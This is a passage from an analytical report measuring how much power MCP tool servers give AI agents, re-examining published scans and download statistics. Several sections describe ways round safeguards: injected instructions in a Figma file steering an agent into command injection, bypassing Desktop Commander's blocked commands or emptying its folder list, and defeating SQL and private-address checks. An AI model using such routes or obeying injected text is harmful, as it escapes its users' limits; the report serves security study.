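Analysis tools can also create an apparent gap between languages. Huang and colleagues' static analyser can't yet process JavaScript, so a survey that used it would have made Python look like the more powerful language.

### Privileged calls that start from a tool

A Chinese study from May 2026 examined fewer servers in more depth. Zhang, Feng and colleagues, in *An Empirical Study of Privilege Usage in Large Language Model MCP Servers*, collected 1,609 servers with more than 20 GitHub stars and drew 200 of them at random. They counted only functions that a tool can trigger:

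1. They located the function behind each tool. Python developers usually mark it with a standard label, while TypeScript developers register tools in several ways that needed separate rules.
2. Starting from that function, they used the code-analysis engine CodeQL to follow the chain of calls until it reached an outside library or service.
3. They gave a language model each outside call, the surrounding code and the file's list of imported libraries, and asked whether the call used a privilege.
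4. They reviewed the model's answers by hand and looked up unfamiliar functions in online documentation.

The 200 servers had 2,923 tools and 8,148 privileged calls, an average of 40.74 calls per server and 2.79 per tool. One server from Amazon Web Services (AWS), with more than 400 tools and over 2,000 privileged calls, raises the per-server average. The other 199 servers average fewer than 31 calls each, by our arithmetic.

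"Privileged" also has a broad meaning here, as the breakdown shows.

| Type of call | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fetching public content from the internet | 3,272 | 40.2% |
| Reading private data on a remote service or database | 1,948 | 23.9% |
| Running local code or commands, or handling local files | 902 | 11.1% |
| Changing data on a remote service or database | 882 | 10.8% |
| Managing cloud services | 565 | 6.9% |
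| Controlling applications | 306 | 3.8% |
| Other | 273 | 3.4% |

The largest group includes mild calls, such as searching public tweets. Zhang and colleagues call the local group "arbitrary command execution", but one of their examples is `os.remove`, which only deletes a file. The 11.1% is also a share of calls, so it doesn't show how many servers or tools can run commands.

The number of privileged calls a tool makes is a poor measure of whether it has more privileges than it needs. Zhang and colleagues argue that a tool should ideally make one such call, and that an average of 2.79 suggests many tools have excess privileges. But a tool that reads a private record and saves a corrected version needs at least two. Counting calls would also rank server A above server B, just as counting powers did.

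About 82% of the calls fetch internet content, read or change remote data, or manage cloud services. What the agent can do with these calls often depends on the credential the user gives the server. Of the 200 servers, 95 use an access token, 9 use a password, and only 6 use OAuth, which can issue temporary permissions for a specific purpose. Another 85 have no authorisation step of their own and rely on the user to approve each call in the host application.

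Zhang and colleagues point out that many users create one long-lasting token with the widest permissions, such as a GitHub token for all of their repositories, because setting up narrower ones is tedious. The same server can therefore do very different things for two users, and its source code won't show the difference.

The sample excludes servers with 20 stars or fewer and servers written in languages other than Python and TypeScript. The language restriction matters for cloud services because, as the researchers observed, cloud providers often write their official servers in Go.

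### Why the newest large scans have much lower numbers

Several larger scans have come out since, but they look for flaws. Kraishan's scan, published in September 2026, covered 14,353 servers from the official MCP registry that had usable source code. Patterns for command injection matched 152 of them (1.06%). Only a sixth of the matches that Kraishan checked by hand were correct, so the corrected estimate is 0.18%, or about 25 servers. Guo and colleagues had found command execution in 17.5% of servers, but their count includes servers that start programs safely, which Kraishan's excludes, so the lower figure doesn't mean that command execution has become rare.

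Kraishan's most common finding concerns incoming network access. The code in 1,373 servers (9.57%) had settings such as disabled authentication or listening on every network connection of the machine. After correction for false alarms, the estimate is 6.83%. A stranger who can reach such a server may be able to use its tools without going through the owner's agent.

Sun and colleagues used VIPER-MCP to examine even more code, 39,884 repositories, and confirmed 106 previously unknown flaws by getting an AI agent to trigger each one. VIPER-MCP excludes tools designed to run commands, so this total doesn't show how many public servers resemble server B.

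The security company Trend Micro also ran into false alarms. For *Hunt Them All*, Oliveira and Fiser used an AI agent to search over 19,000 repositories. It reported 17,558 flaws, and a second pass reduced these to just over 15,000. The researchers took a random sample of 2,287, had a different model select the 438 most convincing, and confirmed 93 by hand, or 4.1% of the sample. The true share could be higher, because the second model may have discarded some real flaws.

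They multiply the 19,000 repositories by 4.1% to estimate that about 770 have exploitable flaws, but the 4.1% is a share of reported flaws, not of repositories. Applying it to the 15,000 reports gives about 610 flaws, in fewer than 610 repositories if some contain more than one.

Oliveira and Fiser dismissed 56.4% of the 438 reports because the AI agent had ignored the context. In some of these cases, the agent warned that an attacker could use SQL injection to change a database, although the server already allowed changes to that database elsewhere in its code. They were right not to count this as a flaw, but someone deciding whether to install the server would want to know that it can change the database.

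### What a code match proves

Servers A and B would each add one to Guo and colleagues' total for commands, so the roughly 1,410 servers in that total could be mostly like A, mostly like B, or any mixture.

Real servers can be harder to classify. Li and colleagues describe blog-publisher, which runs git commands to manage a blog and so resembles server A. However, they found that it doesn't check its inputs properly, so someone could use them to inject other commands. Kennedy describes a comparable flaw in the Framelink server, which has over 600,000 downloads and was written to let agents read designs from the program Figma. One of its functions fetched data by building a command for the program curl that included text from a tool argument. Hidden instructions in a design file could lead an agent to supply an argument containing a second command, which the server would then run.

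A scan of function names would have put Framelink in the right group because it calls a function that starts another program, but it would not have shown that the agent could change what the call did. To find that out, an auditor has to follow the argument through the code. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) shows that results improve when a scan concentrates on the code of the tools. Its researchers examined 41 of the 377 servers they had flagged on the catalogue MCP.so. In 37 of them, a tool argument reached a dangerous function without any check, a much better result than Kraishan's for command injection. The two studies used different rules and samples, so the exact difference doesn't mean much.

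Even a perfect scan of source code can't show how a particular installation is set up or whether it enforces access controls while running, as *Exposed by Design* (2026) points out. A server with an unrestricted shell tool may run in a locked-down container with no network connection, while a server whose code makes a single web request may hold a token for a company's entire cloud account.

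## How many tools put those powers in the agent's hands?

About one tool in twenty lets an agent run commands or code, according to three counts that used different methods. File tools and database tools are each somewhat more common. Most servers offer several tools, so the share of servers with at least one command tool is higher, though probably below a quarter.

These counts cover tools that an agent can call, not functions in source code. But a label such as "file access" applies both to a tool that saves notes in one folder and to one that can overwrite any file on the disk.

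### What 1,856 tools are for

The clearest breakdown comes from a July 2026 study at Tongji University, *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions*. The researchers searched GitHub for MCP projects, ranked them by stars and screened the results by hand. They excluded lists of servers, development frameworks, client programs, projects with MCP as a side feature, and servers that define their tools only while running, which left 100 servers. They connected to each one with a small client, requested its tool list as a host would, and received 1,856 tools in total.

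The researchers used GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to infer each tool's main function from its description. They then reviewed the answers by hand and merged them into six groups. We calculated the approximate numbers of tools from the published shares.

| Main function | Share of tools | Tools |
|---|---|---|
| Platform operation | 44.4% | about 824 |
| Content processing | 22.4% | about 416 |
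| Web access | 14.8% | about 275 |
| Database access | 7.1% | about 132 |
| File access | 6.1% | about 113 |
| Terminal execution | 5.0% | about 93 |

The last four groups match the four powers and together make up a third of the tools. The name "platform operation" suggests actions on one product, such as adding a card to a project board.

The table understates how common the powers are because each tool has only one label. A tool that downloads a report and saves it to disk has two powers but counts only once. GPT-4o also had little information to work from, since 65.2% of the descriptions state only the tool's basic function, in about a dozen words on average. The shares may not hold for the thousands of obscure projects, because the researchers started from the most-starred ones.

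Of the 100 servers, 29% were developer tools, 18% design tools and 17% data management tools. The researchers found web, file, database and terminal tools across different types of server, so a server's type doesn't reliably indicate its powers.

### Powers behind harmless descriptions

The Tongji researchers' main example is Markdownify, a server that converts documents into Markdown, a simple text format. One of its tools takes a web address and has the description "Convert a webpage to markdown", so someone sorting tools by description could easily put it under content processing. The server has to fetch a page before converting it, though, and it originally accepted any address, including those of pages that only the server's own machine could open. A developer later added a check that rejects private addresses, but a user objected that the check was minimal and could be bypassed in known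 ways.

The same researchers collected 53 reported flaws in 45 servers, and 27 of the flaws were command injection. A tool meant to run any command can hardly have this flaw, so most of the 27 must be in tools that were meant to do something narrower but passed text to a shell to do it. More tools can therefore run commands than the 5% whose main function is terminal execution, but the flaws don't show how many more. Some of them are in servers outside the sample behind the 5% figure, and security researchers have good reason to look for command injection first.

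Servers built for other purposes can also give agents access to files. SpiderRating, a site that rates servers with its own scanner, describes one example in *We Scanned 5,928 MCP Servers, Then Manually Audited the Worst Ones*. The example is mcp-chrome, a browser-control server with more than 10,000 GitHub stars. One of its functions reads a file from any path without checking the path, so it could open the user's SSH keys. Another function in the same source file checks that a path is in the temporary folder, so the omission looks like a mistake.

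### Running commands and code

Desktop Commander, a server that lets a chat application operate the user's computer, gives an agent about as much command power as a tool can. Glama's *Claude Desktop Commander MCP* shows the tools as they are presented to the model. `start_process` starts a program from a command line, and `interact_with_process` sends it further input. For example, an agent can start Python and then enter code line by line. By design, the agent can do almost anything the user's own account permits.

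Desktop Commander lets the user list blocked commands and choose which folders the file tools may use. But according to its own security policy, terminal commands can reach files outside those folders, and an agent can get around a blocked command by writing it differently, for instance with the program's full path. The tool descriptions make this worse by telling the model to use the process tools, which ignore the folder limits, for all analysis of local files.

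The agent can also change the limits with `set_config_value`, which edits both lists. Emptying the folder list gives the agent access to the whole disk. According to the tool's description, the model should use it in a separate chat from file and command work.

*CVE-2025-11489 Detail*, an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, quotes the developers as calling the restrictions "guardrails for LLMs" rather than "hardened security boundaries". They recommend running the server in a Docker container for isolation. Glama's copy ran in a container with no folders shared from the host machine, so the same shell tool could not simply open a user's documents.

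A code interpreter inside an application can be as powerful as a shell. One example is the community-made Blender server that vinmay tested. Glama's *execute_blender_code* describes the server's tool as executing "arbitrary Python code in Blender", but that code can also reach the rest of the machine.

Blender also has an official server, a separate project with the same kind of power. Its page warns that the server runs model-written code "without any guards" to stop the code from deleting the user's data or sending it elsewhere. The page recommends using a virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own files) or a system without sensitive information. An artist who installs either server to tidy up a 3D scene gives the agent much the same power as Desktop Commander's shell does.

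Some command tools are more limited. Glama's *Command-Line MCP Server* describes a shell server that sorts commands into classes, such as reading and writing, and controls which folders the agent may use. These limits are only as reliable as the code that checks them, as Desktop Commander's blocked commands show.

Other servers always run the same program but let the agent choose what it does. Several run `kubectl`, which manages Kubernetes, a system for running software in containers across many machines. *Security Audit Finds RCE Risks in 6.2% of MCP Servers* (2026) lists `kubectl_apply`, `delete_resource` and `exec_in_pod` among their tools. An agent with these tools could delete a company's live service. Judging by its name, `exec_in_pod` also runs commands inside a container, so it may amount to a shell on a different machine.

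The narrowest servers run a command that the agent can't alter. SpiderRating's scanner reported command injection in browser-tools-mcp, but a manual check showed that the server only runs a script its developer wrote in full. No tool argument reaches the script, just as none reaches server A's git command.

### Opening files and web addresses

File tools vary mainly in which paths they accept. Desktop Commander's file tools accept any path on the disk if the folder list is empty. The official Filesystem Server accepts only paths in the folders the user lists, although a host can replace that list while the server is running. Server A's `save_note` can write to only one folder and cannot read files. A later section covers how often these limits hold.

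Network tools differ in how freely the agent can choose the address. The official Fetch server takes any web address and returns the page as text. Glama's *Fetch MCP Server* reproduces the server's warning that it can reach local and internal addresses. These may include a company's internal pages or a home router's settings page, which a stranger on the internet normally can't open.

Socket's *fetch-mcp* server refuses to fetch private addresses. It also checks every redirect, so a public page can't forward it to a private one. But the `allow_private_hosts` setting turns the restriction off for a single request. If the agent can set it along with the web address, as the documentation implies, the restriction prevents accidents but doesn't stop an agent that is following someone else's instructions.

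When a tool server connects to a fixed service, the agent chooses only the query. The table of popular servers in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) includes one that searches the web through Brave and one that looks up places and directions on Google Maps. Both use the network on every call, but neither lets the agent contact an arbitrary network address.

### Querying databases

Database tools have an especially wide range because SQL, the standard language for database commands, can both read a single record and delete everything.

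The least restricted example is Glama's *pg_execute_sql* tool, which runs any valid SQL on a PostgreSQL database, including commands that change table structure. It also optionally accepts connection details, so an agent that finds the password for another database may be able to use that database too.

Supabase, a company that hosts databases, has a tool called `execute_sql` that also runs raw SQL. Its reach depends on the web address the user enters when setting up the server. The plain address gives the agent access to every project in the user's organisation. Adding `project_ref` limits the agent to one project, and adding `read_only` makes queries run under a database account that can't write. Supabase recommends both settings, and its dashboard fills them in, but a user who copies the plain address from the setup instructions gets neither.

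Some tools allow only certain kinds of statement. duckdb-mcp lets the user permit changes to data while blocking statements that load outside code or attach other databases. It blocks those two kinds by default, even when the user turns on the tool for running statements. This is sensible because loading outside code would let an agent with database access run programs.

The tool in Glama's *execute-query* relies on checking the text of each query. It blocks statements that delete whole tables and requires updates and deletions to include a condition selecting rows. This prevents the common mistake of leaving the condition out, but a condition that is true of every row, such as `WHERE 1=1`, would pass unless the code has another check. Supabase's read-only account is a stronger limit because the database itself rejects writes, however the agent words the query.

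Read-only tools can still expose every customer record, and they can be hard to tell apart from unrestricted ones. Google Cloud's *MCP Tools Reference* describes an `execute_sql` tool that accepts one SQL statement or a sequence of them. Google Cloud also has an `execute_sql_readonly` tool whose SQL argument is described identically, so an auditor couldn't tell the two tools apart by that argument alone.

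A prepared query gives the agent the least freedom. In the example from *postgres-sql*, a documentation page for MCP Toolbox for Databases, the developer writes a query that looks up flights and returns at most ten rows. The agent supplies only an airline and a flight number. It can't use these values to choose a different table or turn the search into a deletion.

### How other counts compare

Security companies have sorted many more tools than the Tongji researchers, but explain their sorting less. Straiker, which sells security for AI agents, catalogued 130,667 tools on more than 17,651 servers in *The Supply Chain Under Every Agent*. PolicyLayer, which sells a gateway that checks an agent's tool calls against a customer's rules, covers 517,973 tools on 32,820 servers in the July edition of *The State of MCP Security* (2026). We calculated both companies' percentages in this table from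 their published figures.

| Share of tools | Tongji University | Straiker | PolicyLayer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commands and code | 5.0% | 5.0% | 4.4% |
| Files | 6.1% | 7.9% | – |
| Databases | 7.1% | 8.7% | – |
| Network | 14.8% | 7.0% | – |

Straiker counted 2,913 shell tools and 3,557 that execute code, which make up the 5.0%. It also counted 11,432 database tools, 10,319 file tools and 9,155 network tools. The five groups add up to the 28.6% of tools that the company calls dangerous "on their face", so it must have put each tool in only one group. "Dangerous" here means that a tool has one of these powers, whether or not its code has a flaw.

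Straiker describes its method in one line, as static analysis, behavioural testing and inspection of descriptions. It gives no error rate and doesn't say whether a file tool confined to one folder counts as dangerous. How Straiker counts tools might also explain the gap in network tools, if it left out those that contact only one fixed service.

PolicyLayer takes tool lists from published code, from the documentation or from running the server, then classifies each tool mainly by the verb in its name and partly by its arguments. Its "execute" group includes shells, scripts and commands inside containers, but also SQL tools without a read-only limit, so the 4.4% isn't purely a count of command tools. PolicyLayer's *MCP tool risk levels* rates the group as high risk because the effects depend on the arguments the agent supplies.

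The company has verified only 0.3% of its classifications, and some look wrong. It lists `high_refund_ratio`, a tool on the payment company Stripe's server, among the tools that move money, although the name suggests a statistic about refunds. PolicyLayer's June edition also lists a server that draws charts among those with no read-only tools.

PolicyLayer's data on arguments are even less reliable. In June, 15% of servers had arguments with names such as `path` or `command`. In July, after the sample had grown sixteenfold, only 1.7% did. The added servers are unlikely to take file paths so rarely, so PolicyLayer probably failed to collect the arguments for many of them, perhaps because it took their tools from documentation that lists only tool names.

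The close agreement on commands and code is encouraging, but the counts could still share an error. All three depend at least partly on names and descriptions, and none distinguishes a shell that can run any command from a fixed program with a few options. Both companies also benefit commercially when customers think tool servers are dangerous.

*Security Audit Finds RCE Risks in 6.2% of MCP Servers* has a lower figure for command execution, at most 1.6% of tools. The makers of Veritensor, an open-source scanner, ran it on 2,023 servers with 10,994 tools and flagged 427 tools (3.9%) for lacking safeguards, such as a step that asks the user to confirm. They report 174 findings of command execution, 80 of database changes and 71 of unrestricted file writes. The 1.6% assumes that every command finding belongs to a different tool. The title overstates how many servers risk remote code execution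 (RCE), because the 6.2% covers servers with any of the scanner's findings, including servers that only read an access key from their settings.

### From tools to servers

A single command tool is enough to give an agent free use of a machine, so the share of servers that have one matters more to a user than the share of tools. The two shares can differ widely. Desktop Commander has seven tools for starting, sending input to, listing and stopping processes, so the roughly 93 terminal tools in the Tongji sample could come from a dozen of its 100 servers or from most of them. AdButler's server has 622 tools, so if one of them were an unrestricted shell, it would barely change the share of tools that run commands.

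PolicyLayer found at least one "execute" tool on 8,588 servers (26.2%). The data don't show that these can execute arbitrary commands, as its report says, or that they can do so "on its host", as its summary adds. An SQL tool may be able to change only a remote database, and a tool with "run" in its name may only produce a report.

The code scans give another reason to think 26.2% is too high. Guo and colleagues found functions that start other programs in 17.5% of servers, and functions that either start programs or run text as code in at most 35.9%. The agent can direct only some of that code. Unless the scan missed a great many such functions, a quarter of all servers could have a genuine command or code tool only if most of the servers with these functions let the agent control them.

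vinmay's scan of 50 projects, about a third of which could run shell commands, is small and hard to interpret. Its 1,139 findings come from 18 projects, and another 22 projects had none, which leaves ten unaccounted for. A third of the 50 would be nearly every project with any findings at all. Ten of the 50 had at least four of reachscan's kinds of power.

Servers that anyone can reach over the internet seem to offer commands less often. The security company Censys scanned for them in April and found 12,520 services, 11,379 of which listed at least one tool (*MCP Servers on the Internet*, 2026). Censys classified the services by matching tool names against patterns, without calling any of the tools. It classed 687 services (6.0% of those with tools, by our arithmetic) as offering system control, such as shell access or process management, and 1,056 (9.3%) as offering direct database queries.

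About 90 of the services had a tool with a name like `run_command` or `shell_exec`. Some of these services may be demonstrations or decoys, as Censys suspects of one server that appeared to expose a company's access keys. One that looked real, called mac-bridge, seemed to run on someone's personal laptop and offered a full shell, control of other applications and access to the clipboard. MCP doesn't require a login, so unless the owner has added one, strangers can use that shell.

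## Do the most used servers give agents more power?

The most used servers probably do give agents more power. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government research body, examined 177,436 public tools in a study published in March 2026. Tools that change something outside the model made up 36.0% of the tools but 64.8% of downloads. The code scan by Li and colleagues also suggests this once an error in reading one of its tables is corrected, although they concluded the opposite.

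Both results are weaker than they look because about two dozen servers account for most of the downloads, and popular projects tend to contain more code, which gives a scanner more to find.

### How AISI sorted the tools

AISI's *How are AI Agents used?* summarises the study, and a full paper describes it in detail. The researchers searched GitHub for MCP projects with at least one star and added servers from the Smithery registry. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, removed entries that were only documentation or unrelated code, which left 19,388 of 73,338 candidates. The researchers took the tools from each project's README, the introductory page of a repository, so the data excludes tools that the README doesn't mention.

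The same model then sorted the tools on two scales. The first is direct impact, which it judged separately for each tool:

- A perception tool gathers information, for example by searching the web or querying a database.
- A reasoning tool processes information, as a calculator or a planning aid does.
- An action tool changes something outside the model. It might edit a file, run code, click a button on a web page or send a message.

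The other scale is generality, which the model rated for each server as a whole, so every tool has the same label as its server. A server is narrow-purpose if it works in a fixed environment, such as one company's service, and general-purpose if it works in an open one, such as the whole web or any folder on a disk.

| Label | Share of tools | Share of downloads |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | 50.6% | 31.7% |
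| Reasoning | 13.4% | 3.3% |
| Action | 36.0% | 64.8% |
| Narrow-purpose | 85.7% | 54.6% |
| General-purpose | 14.3% | 45.4% |

The action category doesn't match the four powers in this report well. A tool that can read any file on the disk, including the user's SSH keys, counts as perception, while server A's `save_note` counts as action.

The label "general-purpose" is closer to unscoped power. AISI's instructions to the model gave Desktop Commander, the server with the unrestricted shell, as an example. But the label also covers web scraping, which may only involve fetching public pages. Narrow-purpose servers can still do serious damage. AISI's examples include a narrow-purpose server that can send cryptocurrency without further approval. The number of servers that can make payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

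### How the mix changed

AISI collected monthly download counts for November 2024 to February 2026 from npm and PyPI, the main package sites for JavaScript and Python. Over that time, the action share of downloads rose from 27% to 65%. (The starting figure is 24% in AISI's summary.) The general-purpose share rose from 41% to 50%.

Users were downloading existing general-purpose servers more, but developers weren't publishing proportionally more of them. The general-purpose share of published servers stayed at about 21%.

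The 27% starting point dates from when few people used MCP. Monthly downloads rose from about 80,000 in early 2025 to 14 million a year later. The action share for the whole period, 64.8%, is almost the same as the share at the end, which suggests that the share reached about that level before most of the downloads happened.

Companies' own servers changed even more. Among servers that AISI identified as coming from registered businesses, such as Stripe, GitHub and Microsoft, the action share of downloads rose from 21% to 71%. These servers have only 8,469 tools (4.8% of the total) but received 45 million of the 78 million downloads (58%).

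At first, most of the growth in action tools came from tools for particular programs and services. Later it came from "computer use", meaning control of a browser, a phone or a desktop. AISI's examples include Microsoft's Playwright server, which controls a browser, and tools that operate Mac applications through scripts. About 94% of general-purpose downloads involved action.

Tools that run code played only a small part in the early growth. One reason may be that many coding agents already have a shell, so their users have little need to install another, whereas a browser adds a new ability. AISI doesn't test this explanation. The rise from 27% to 65% mostly reflects agents that can open web pages and act on them, which is a broad form of network power, rather than an increase in shell access.

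### What a download measures

AISI could find download counts for only 3,854 of the 19,388 servers (20%), which have 42,498 of the tools (24%). If those servers give agents more power than most, comparing their downloads with the full list of tools would exaggerate the role of popularity. We calculate from AISI's counts that 64% of them have at least one action tool, slightly more than the 58% of all servers that do. That difference is probably too small to explain much of the gap between 36.0% and 64.8%.

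Download counts also record only that a person or an automated process installed a package, not how often it was used. A company that sets up a new virtual machine for every coding job may add a download each time, while a person who runs the same installed copy every day for a year adds one. The counts leave out remote servers and the ready-made connectors in products such as Claude, though omitting remote servers matters less when measuring power over the user's own computer.

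Developers are probably overrepresented as a result. AISI compared the downloads with Smithery's usage counts for January to August 2025, which include remote servers. Servers for software development and other IT work accounted for 90% of the downloads but 80% of the uses on Smithery.

AISI also has no record of which tools an agent called, so when it divides a server's downloads among its tools, it treats each installation as one use of every tool on the server. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) lists 21 tools for Playwright in the tested setup. One installation would therefore count as 21 uses, including one of `browser_run_code` and one of `browser_close`, even if the agent only looked at a single page.

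Suppose ten people install a weather server with one tool and one person installs Playwright, which has 21. If each installation counts as one use of every tool on the server, Playwright has 9% of the installations but 21 of the 31 uses, or 68%. Most of Playwright's tools are action tools, although a few, such as `browser_console_messages`, only read information.

Counting every tool in each installation could inflate the action share if popular action servers have unusually many tools. AISI compares this method with counting each installation once, for different fields of work. IT servers have 94% of downloads when every tool counts and 90% when each installation counts once, while business and finance servers have 4% and 5%. These differences are small, but they could be larger for action tools.

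The biggest weakness of this result is that it depends on so few servers. On npm, 13 servers account for 79.3% of downloads, and on PyPI, another 13 account for 42.9%. The download shares therefore mostly describe about two dozen programs, and one newly popular server could change them noticeably. They still reflect what people install, but they can't support a general rule that more powerful servers attract more users.

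*MCP-Eco* (Tounoussi, Sayagh and colleagues, 2026) offers another way to measure popularity. The researchers searched software projects for the configuration files that list which MCP servers an agent should connect to. They found 9,200 entries and matched 5,975 of them to known servers. Each entry reflects a developer's choice for a particular project, so repeated automatic downloads don't inflate the count. However, they warn that an entry doesn't show that anyone used the server. Their data also include 284,845 tool records, which a researcher could sort by power to check whether AISI's pattern holds.

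The share of published tools is also uncertain, because it depends on which servers a study collects. AISI classed 67% of tools as software development and IT. Tang, Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol*, extracted 1,328,233 tools from source code, more than seven times as many as AISI, and put 15% of those they could classify under software development. Much of the gap arises because Tang and colleagues put infrastructure (11.3%), data, the web and AI in separate categories. But AISI also left out GitHub projects without stars and tools that appear only in code. The action share in a wider collection might differ noticeably from 36.0%.

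### How well people agreed with the labels

AISI asked people to label samples of the tools and servers without seeing the model's answers. They agreed with the model on direct impact 81% of the time, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.7. For generality, six people labelled 100 servers each and agreed with the model 72% of the time, with a kappa of 0.3.

Fleiss' kappa is a measure of how far several raters agree beyond what chance would produce. *Rating experiments in forestry*, which applies it to people choosing which trees to mark, gives the formula for two labels:

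κ = (p₀ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ), where pₑ = p² + (1 − p)²

Here p₀ is the share of paired ratings that agree, and p is the share of all ratings that use one of the two labels. pₑ is the agreement expected if raters assigned the labels at random in those proportions. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

For example, suppose two raters each call 28% of servers general-purpose and 72% narrow-purpose. By chance, they would both choose "general-purpose" for about 8% of servers and "narrow-purpose" for about 52%, so they would agree on 60%. If they actually agree on 72%, their agreement is 12 percentage points above chance out of a possible 40, so κ = (0.72 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) = 0.3.

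These numbers are only an illustration. AISI presents the 72% as agreement between people and the model but elsewhere in the paper describes kappa as a comparison across the human raters, so the two figures may come from different calculations.

*Dataset search in biodiversity research* describes a common verbal scale on which a kappa below 0.4 is "fair" and one between 0.6 and 0.8 is "substantial". Kappa can understate agreement when nearly everything belongs under one label, because chance agreement is then very high. For example, in *A Two-Dimensional Study of the Model Context Protocol*, by Chidambaram, Dalle Lucca Tosi and Cabot (2026), two of them judged whether 380 code repositories were genuine projects or toys, and agreed on 97.8%. Their kappa (Cohen's version, for two raters) was only 0.66, because almost all the repositories were genuine. A measure that is less affected by such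 lopsided samples gave 0.98.

Most tool servers are narrow-purpose, so the same effect may have lowered AISI's kappa of 0.3. But 72% agreement is weak even without kappa. The model labelled about 21% of published servers general-purpose, so someone who called every server narrow-purpose without reading anything would have agreed with it on about 79% of a typical sample, compared with the six raters' 72%.

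The 45.4% is not necessarily as unreliable, because errors among thousands of rarely installed servers barely affect a share of downloads. Some of the popular servers are also easy to classify, such as Playwright, which is clearly general-purpose because it can open any web page. But a single mistake among npm's top 13 could move the figure by several points. Checking those servers by hand would test the download share much better than labelling another hundred at random. For now, the finding about action tools is better supported than the one about general-purpose tools.

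### What Li and colleagues' star table counts

GitHub stars are a different measure of popularity. A star is a public bookmark that any GitHub user can give a project, whether or not they have installed it.

Li and colleagues compared star counts with the sensitive functions they found in 2,562 servers. Their table lists what they describe as calls to those functions. The total is highest, at 1,837, for projects with 10 stars or fewer, and it falls as the number of stars rises. They conclude that less popular servers do more dangerous things than popular ones.

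But the numbers can't be calls, because each column adds up exactly to a number of servers that the paper gives elsewhere:

- Total: 1,837 + 504 + 164 + 47 + 9 + 1 = 2,562, the number of servers in the study.
- System functions: 834 + 238 + 112 + 43 + 9 + 1 = 1,237, the number of servers with such functions.
- Network functions: 1,079 + 240 + 77 + 32 + 9 + 1 = 1,438, again the number of servers.
- File functions: 367 + 122 + 86 + 29 + 8 + 1 = 613, likewise.
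- Memory functions: 10 + 7 + 4 + 2 + 2 + 0 = 25, likewise.

The row for projects with more than 50,000 stars confirms that the table counts servers rather than calls. Its total is 1, but it has a 1 under each of files, network and system. The 1 must be a server that contains all three kinds of function, because a single call can't belong to three categories.

Obscure servers have the highest total simply because there are so many of them. To compare the groups fairly, we divided each figure by the number of servers in its row. The table below combines the two highest star ranges, which together have only ten servers.

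| GitHub stars | Servers | With system functions | With file functions | With network functions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 | 1,837 | 834 (45.4%) | 367 (20.0%) | 1,079 (58.7%) |
| 11–100 | 504 | 238 (47.2%) | 122 (24.2%) | 240 (47.6%) |
| 101–1,000 | 164 | 112 (68.3%) | 86 (52.4%) | 77 (47.0%) |
| 1,001–10,000 | 47 | 43 (91.5%) | 29 (61.7%) | 32 (68.1%) |
| Over 10,000 | 10 | 10 (100%) | 9 (90.0%) | 10 (100%) |
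| All | 2,562 | 1,237 (48.3%) | 613 (23.9%) | 1,438 (56.1%) |

Servers with 1,001–10,000 stars are twice as likely to have system functions as those in the least popular group, and three times as likely to have file functions. This is the opposite of what Li and colleagues concluded.

Chance is unlikely to explain the rise in system functions. The 91.5% is uncertain because the 1,001–10,000 star group has only 47 servers, but a 95% confidence interval runs from about 80% to 97%, far above the 45.4% for obscure servers. Network functions, by contrast, are less common in the two middle groups than among servers with 10 stars or fewer, and are more common than in that lowest group only above 1,000 stars.

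### Why more matches need not mean more power

The corrected table still counts code-level power, which matters especially when comparing popular and obscure projects, because popular ones are usually larger.

If every source file had a 5% chance of containing a system function, whatever the project does, a server with 10 files would have a 40% chance of at least one match (1 − 0.95¹⁰), and one with 50 files would have a 92% chance (1 − 0.95⁵⁰). These hypothetical numbers show almost the same rise as the real table, even though a file in the larger project is no more likely to contain a system function than one in the smaller project.

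Large projects also contain code that has nothing to do with their tools. Test and installation scripts often start other programs, and some popular repositories are whole applications whose developers added an MCP server later. Li and colleagues' system category also includes reading environment settings, which a mature project is more likely to do somewhere in its code.

Li and colleagues don't adjust for the size of the code, so their data can't separate these explanations from a real difference in power. The table is good evidence against the claim that popular servers are more restrained, but only weak evidence that they expose more power to agents. A better test would trace the calls from each tool, as Zhang and colleagues did for their 200 servers, and compare the results by star range.

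*Parasites in the Toolchain* offers some evidence from individual tools, where the size of the code matters less. It found 370 servers with tools that fetch outside text, read private data or send data out, and 82 of them (22%) had at least 100 stars. Risky tools therefore aren't confined to obscure projects, as the paper concludes. They are more common in popular projects only if less than 22% of all 1,360 servers in the study had at least 100 stars. In Li and colleagues' sample, only 8.6% of servers had more than 100. A similar share in this study would mean that risky tools were much more common in popular projects, but its 1,360 servers may have been more popular overall than those in Li's sample.

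A server's star count is also a poor guide to how carefully it controls access to its powers. *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (2026) examined 6,137 servers for a flaw in which a server remembers that one caller had permission and then accepts requests from others. It classed 48.1% of servers with up to 50 stars as secure, but only 34.8% of those with more than 1,000. That last group has fewer than 100 servers, so the difference may not be meaningful, but there is no sign that popular servers are more secure. This flaw is separate from a server's powers, since a server can have a shell tool and still check every caller properly.

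Tools with the same power can also differ widely in popularity. Tang and colleagues found 18 tools on different servers that send an email through Gmail, and the projects behind them had from 0 to 1,015 stars.

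## How many servers keep file access within its intended limits?

No audit has established what share of servers keep file access within its intended limits. *My Credentials, Please* (October 2026) comes closest. Its testing system, MCP-FSD, flagged missing or weak path checks in about two thirds of the servers whose code it analysed. When it ran a selection of tools, it confirmed 150 cases in which a tool went beyond its limits, nearly all by returning the contents of a file it had no reason to read.

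Neither number shows how many servers keep file access within its intended limits, because most of the flags are suspicions that nobody has tested and the 150 cases come from an unstated number of attempts.

### What counts as exceeding a scope

MCP-FSD deals with local servers, which run with all of the user's file permissions. A tool exceeds its scope if someone who can influence its arguments, for example through prompt injection, can make it touch files that its stated job and the user's setup don't justify. In symbols, a tool t exceeds its scope when

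Reach(t) ⊄ B(t; d)

Reach(t) is everything those arguments can make the tool do to files. Each effect is a pair: a file, and either "read" or "write". If E(t, a) is the set of effects from one set of arguments a, and A(t) is the collection of arguments that an attacker can steer, then

Reach(t) = ⋃ E(t, a), taken over all a in A(t)

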